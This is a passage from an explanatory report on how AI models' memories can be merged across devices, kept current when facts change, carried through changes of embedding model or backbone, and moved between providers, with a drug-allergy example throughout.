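A memory state has no separate records to compare. For example, if *z* in the *RPMem* gate is fixed at 0.9, each update multiplies the old memory by 0.9 and adds the new session with a weight of 0.1. In this example, the user has chat A on her phone and chat B on her laptop. The table shows how much the old memory and each chat contribute to the final memory.

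| How the software updates the memory | Old memory | A | B |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, then B, in one copy | 0.81 | 0.09 | 0.10 |
| B, then A, in one copy | 0.81 | 0.10 | 0.09 |
| A on the phone, B on the laptop, then the average | 0.90 | 0.05 | 0.05 |

The order makes little difference here, but averaging roughly halves the weight of each new chat. With ten devices, a chat on one of them would have a weight of 0.01.

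RPMem's *z* varies with what the memory already contains, so merging the copies exactly requires processing chat B again on top of the phone's memory. If *z* were constant and the software had kept the old memory *h*, it could instead multiply the phone's memory by 0.9, add the laptop's, and subtract 0.9*h*.

Replacing RPMem's learned gate with a plain average of all session memories reduced accuracy on PERMA from 85.5% to 45.5%, well below the model's score with no history. This test averaged sessions, not replicas, but the result is a reason not to expect that averaging two memories gives a usable one.

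The delta rule has a different problem, which is that the software can't choose the right way to merge two copies without knowing what the user said on each device. In the earlier two-number example, a lookup for "drug allergies" returns (3, 1) for "penicillin" and (1, 4) for "none". Suppose both devices start with "penicillin" and the user tells each of them about her negative test while they are offline. Each writes the change (−2, 3) and now correctly returns "none". If the software merges the copies by adding both changes to the old state, the lookup returns (−1, 7), which represents neither answer. Averaging the copies would give the correct (1, 4). But if she had told only the phone, averaging would give (2, 2.5), halfway between the two answers, and adding the changes would have worked.

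Deletion markers don't work inside a state either, because there is no record for a marker to identify. If the software averages a cleaned state with an old one, about half of the allergy's trace comes back. To prevent this, the software would have to put a version number on the whole state and reject any copy made before the deletion.

The practical solution is for devices to exchange sessions instead of memory states. Each device would replay the sessions in an agreed order and arrive at the same memory. This looks feasible because RPMem's encoded sessions are small and quick to add. But the devices would then be synchronising a dated list of sessions with deletion markers, which is much like synchronising an external store. Alternatively, the provider could keep a single copy that only its server can update.

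The rows in Li's memory table are easier to combine. If the phone has new rows for the user's doctor and the laptop has new rows for her favourite spice, the software can add both sets to one table in either order. Li proposes combining a company's facts with a user's own in the same way.

Facts stored under the same phrase still share rows, however. If the user mentions a penicillin allergy on her phone and a nut allergy on her laptop, the later write replaces the earlier one, even though both are true. A database would keep both because they would have different record numbers. Rows from two devices also wouldn't have been trained together, as Li's usually are, so the model might recall them less well.

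### One memory for the phone, the car and the home

In *Mi-Memory*, Liu, Teng and colleagues (2026) describe a memory system that covers phones, cars, wearables and home devices. They call themselves the Darwin Agent Team and appear to work for Xiaomi, which makes all of these products.

In their main example, a parent is driving a child to basketball training and asks the car's assistant whether there is anything to check. No single device has enough information for a useful answer. A camera at home has recorded what may be the training bag by the door, the phone's calendar has the start time, and the car can work out whether there is time to go back. The parent has also previously told the assistant that the child keeps spare shoes at school.

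The system saves each observation as an event, with its device, time and visibility. For each new event, the software searches for related ones, and a language model decides whether to start a new group, add the event to an existing group or leave it separate. It also records causal links between events. By following those links, a search about training can find an event about a bag by the door, although the two share few words.

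On the team's own benchmark, this part of the system met 35.2% of the scoring criteria, compared with 30.5% for Mem0. But it was the weakest of the four methods tested at resolving contradictory evidence, scoring 33.3% against Mem0's 45.3%. The team suggests that the design focuses too much on linking events and too little on whose evidence it is and how recent it is. This is a serious weakness for synchronisation, because if the car still has the penicillin allergy and the phone has the negative test, finding both records is less useful when the system then relies on the wrong one.

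A lighter version called LiteMem keeps the memory as text files under Git, a version-control system. LiteMem scored 90.8% on a test based on LoCoMo, against 93.6% for the full system and 65.8% for a model with the history in its prompt and no memory system. Git merges edits to different parts of a file and reports a conflict when two people change the same line, so it is good at reconciling copies. It also keeps old versions, so the line about penicillin stays in Git's history after it is deleted. The team did not test synchronisation between copies.

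The driving scenario is an illustration, and nobody has tested it from start to finish. The open problems *Mi-Memory* lists include combining memories across devices without a central store and ensuring that a deleted fact stops affecting summaries and profiles. The paper is therefore better evidence about how to collect memories from many devices than about how to keep them consistent.

### When a fact stops being true

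Even a single, perfectly synchronised memory can be out of date, and this can be worse than having no memory. Zhou, Ouyang and colleagues (2026), in *TEPA*, tested a simulated agent that had to choose a tool for each of 160 tasks and could remember which tools had worked before. In one phase, the researchers reversed which tools were correct without telling the agent. These are the success rates in that phase, averaged over 50 runs:

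| Memory | Success after the reversal |
|---|---|
| Append-only, which keeps everything in use | 21.0% |
| Last write wins | 21.0% |
| No memory | 30.9% |
| Reactive forgetting, which clears the memory after failures | 79.6% |
| TEPA | 95.0% |

The result was almost the same when the agent ran real tools on real files.

Last write wins did so badly because, in this test, it saved only successful attempts. The old tool kept failing, so there was often no newer record to replace the old one. On a separate benchmark where each new fact was stated directly, last write wins and TEPA both scored 89.0%, while append-only memory scored 58.3%. Last write wins may therefore be good enough for a user who tells her assistant when something has changed.

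TEPA files each memory under a key, such as "drug allergies", and counts the observations that support it (*s*) and contradict it (*f*). It estimates the probability that the memory still holds as

(*s* + 1) / (*s* + *f* + 2)

By default, TEPA retires a memory when this estimate falls below 0.3 after at least five observations, or when, after at least three, about a third or fewer of the recent ones support it. Searches no longer return a retired memory, but TEPA archives it and can restore it. Most of TEPA's remaining errors came just after the reversal, before it had enough evidence to react.

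These thresholds suit a tool that sometimes fails by chance, but they would be wrong for a medical test. If the user has mentioned her penicillin allergy once and then reports one negative test result, the estimate is (1 + 1) / (1 + 1 + 2) = 0.5 from only two observations, so TEPA would keep the allergy active. A good system would need to give more weight to a laboratory result than to a passing remark.

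Another test reversed users' preferences. After the reversal, agents with append-only memory succeeded 13.8% of the time, compared with 83.7% for agents with no memory and 87.2% for agents using a version of TEPA that tries out new memories before adopting them. Over the whole test, this version did no better than no memory, so its main benefit there was preventing memory from doing harm.

The tool and preference tests used fixed programs in place of a language model. This isolates the effect of the memory, but a capable model that saw both the allergy and a later negative test might well work out which one to trust. The researchers also defined the keys in advance, whereas in ordinary chats the software would have to recognise that "drug allergies" and "that rash I got from antibiotics" belong under the same key. On questions that required combining several facts, TEPA scored only 4%.

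Native memory can also adapt to changes. On PersonaMem-v2's questions about what is currently true of the user, RPMem scored 47.3%, against 34.0% for a model with the full history in its prompt, though RPMem's gate was trained on that benchmark.

### Replacing the embedding model

A provider that changes its embedding model has to recompute every embedding from the text, because the same position in two models' lists of numbers can mean different things. Suppose an old model represents penicillin as (0.9, 0.1) and amoxicillin as (0.8, 0.2), while a new one represents them as (0.1, 0.9) and (0.2, 0.8). Within either model, the cosine similarity of the two drugs is about 0.99. But if the software compares the new model's amoxicillin with the old model's penicillin, the similarity is only 0.35, and a search for amoxicillin may miss a stored penicillin allergy. Often the lists also have different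 lengths, so the software can't compare them at all.

The provider can build the new index alongside the old one and switch when the new one is complete. Until then, it has to apply every addition and deletion to both, or a record that the user deletes during the change could reappear after it. This is quick for one person, but a service with 400 million users, like the one RedMem-Store supports, would need 40 billion new embeddings even at 100 records each. A provider that had kept only the old embeddings could not build the new index, because the new embeddings have to be computed from the original text.

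### Replacing the backbone

An adapter works only with the backbone it was made for. Its matrices have to match the sizes of the model's layers, so an adapter for a layer that takes 4,096 numbers won't work with one that takes 2,560. Even if the sizes match, the adapter could have quite different effects in another model, because it makes small corrections to particular weights in the original. A Metis state has the same limitation, because the trained parts of one model determine how to write and read it.

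RPMem reduces this problem because the provider can keep the merged memory and train only a new decoder. To test this, the researchers reused the session encoder they had trained with Qwen3-8B and trained a decoder for each of four other models. They compared the results with those of an encoder and decoder trained from scratch for each new model. Accuracy figures are averaged over seven PERMA settings, and GPU-hours are the number of graphics processors multiplied by the training time.

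| New backbone | Trained from scratch | Encoder carried over | GPU-hours for the new decoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 69.2% | 83.0% | 54 |
| Ministral-3-8B | 70.9% | 86.7% | 60 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 81.1% | 94.7% | 247 |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 82.7% | 94.2% | 1,229 |

The comparison favours the carried-over encoder, which had already been through the training data five times, while the systems trained from scratch saw it once. The researchers also trained a new gate for each backbone, so the table shows that the encoder can be reused, but not what happens to a memory a user has already built up.

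Another experiment tested that on one PERMA setting. Halfway through each user's history, the researchers replaced the backbone and decoder but kept the memory and the old gate. After a switch from Qwen3-4B to Qwen3-8B, accuracy was 85.4%, compared with 91.4% when the new model's own gate was used throughout. After a switch from Qwen3-8B to Qwen3-4B, it was 76.0%, compared with 86.0%. The memory still worked after each switch, but with some loss of accuracy. Qwen3-4B averaged 79.8% on similar PERMA settings with the full history in its prompt, so when switching to the smaller model, it might have been better to give it the text of the history instead of the memory.

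One decoder can serve all of a provider's users, so the computation needed to train it matters less to a large provider. The researchers estimate that with 100,000 users, each asking ten questions a day, and a new backbone every month, RPMem would need 53% less computation than LightMem. With 1,000 users, each person would have to ask about 159 questions a day for the two to need the same amount. The researchers tested only models much smaller than the best commercial ones, for which a decoder could take far more computation to train.

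RPMem's memory depends on the frozen encoder that produced it, so it is also less independent of models than it seems. A provider switching to a better encoder would need the text of the old sessions to convert them, just as it would if it replaced its embedding model.

### Moving between assistants

Users who switch providers mostly transfer their memory as text. According to Anthropic's *Import and export your memory from Claude*, Claude supplies a prompt for requesting every stored memory, in the user's own words where possible and with dates if available. The user pastes the prompt into her old assistant, then pastes the answer into Claude, which extracts the key information and saves it as separate entries. To export from Claude, she can copy her memory from the settings page or ask for it word for word in a chat.

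Anthropic describes memory import as experimental. It also warns that Claude focuses on work and may not keep unrelated personal details. A penicillin allergy, for example, could easily be lost, so the user should check that it was imported.

Gemini can import memories and complete chats. Google's *Import from other AI platforms to Gemini Apps* describes a similar copied prompt for memories. To import chats, users upload the .zip files that ChatGPT and Claude provide when they export their data. Each file can be up to 5 gigabytes, and users can upload five a day. The feature is limited to adults with personal accounts, and Google's instructions exclude the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the United Kingdom. Google was still promoting the tool in November (*ICYMI*, 2026). Google also uses imported chats to improve its services, including by training AI models.

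OpenAI's guide to ChatGPT's memory does not describe an import tool, but a user can paste in a list and ask ChatGPT to remember it. The newsletter post *How to Divorce Your Chatbot* (Tech and Social Cohesion, 2026) reports that Meta now accepts chat files from other services. It also describes a new portability tool from the Center for Democracy and Technology, an American advocacy group.

Asking an assistant to list its memories is an unreliable way to export them. In the audit by Jarin and colleagues, when asked what it remembered, ChatGPT named fewer than half as many attributes as it revealed when asked about each one. Anthropic's longer prompt may do better, but it asks only for a date and the content, so even a complete list would lose information. If the old assistant had guessed an allergy from a mention of a rash, the new one might record it as something the user had said.

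Moving memories to another assistant also creates more copies. The old assistant's list of exported memories is stored in a new chat, and Gemini creates another chat when it imports them. Deleting a fact, such as an allergy, from one service does not delete it from the other. Google says that uploading a chat file again adds new conversations and overwrites ones imported earlier. If the user has deleted an imported chat from Gemini, a second upload might bring it back, just as a phone that was offline can restore a deleted record when it syncs.

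### One store for several assistants

Global Memory Workshop's *The Future of Personal AI* (2026) proposes a more ambitious design, in which all assistants use one memory store that the user controls instead of copying memories between them. The workshop took place at Stanford University in March, and its organisers included the Gates Foundation, the Mozilla Foundation and Amazon Web Services.

In this design, the store holds readable entries, each with a time, source, category and confidence level. An assistant must request entries through a control layer, which checks the user's permissions, returns only what the task requires and logs the access. A pharmacy's assistant could learn about the penicillin allergy without seeing details of the user's job. Assistants could also add, correct and delete entries, so a correction made through one would be available to all.

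The workshop calls for a common standard for these entries, including ways to express uncertainty and how long a fact is valid. The standard would also separate what users have said from what models have inferred, which today's pasted lists don't do.

A shared store would remove many conflicts between replicas if assistants consulted it each time. But once an assistant has received the allergy information, it may save it in its own memory or mention it in a chat, and the control layer can't take it back. The workshop leaves open how a withdrawal of consent should spread through connected services.

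Another obstacle is commercial, since the companies with the most personal information benefit from keeping it hard to move, as the workshop acknowledges. Few people adopted earlier personal data stores, partly because users had to host them themselves and few applications supported them. Language models make such a store easier to fill and read, but they don't give a large provider a reason to open its own memory to competitors.

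### What a portable native memory could be

None of these tools or proposals covers native memory, and the right to portability probably doesn't either. If two assistants both used native memory, there are at least three things a user might take from one to the other.

One way to move a user's memory between providers is as a file of numbers in a shared format. RPMem's merged memory is the closest existing example, and at about 0.6 megabytes it would be easy to transfer. However, every provider would have to adopt the same frozen encoder and train decoders for its own models. The user couldn't read the file, correct it or remove her health information before handing it over. The new provider couldn't distinguish what she said from what the old system inferred, or easily check whether someone had tampered with the file. RPMem also recalls exact facts poorly, which makes it unsuitable for information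 such as a drug allergy.

Another possibility is to copy the memory's behaviour. The old assistant would answer thousands of questions about the user, and the new provider would train its own memory on the answers. This needs no shared format and works between any two models. However, it would also copy the old assistant's mistakes, such as an invented allergy.

The remaining option is to move the text and let the new provider build its own native memory from it, which a hypernetwork can do quickly. The user could read and correct the text before moving it. She would need to move her chats as well as a short list of facts, because the list wouldn't capture her writing style or the many small preferences that a learned memory picks up from whole conversations.
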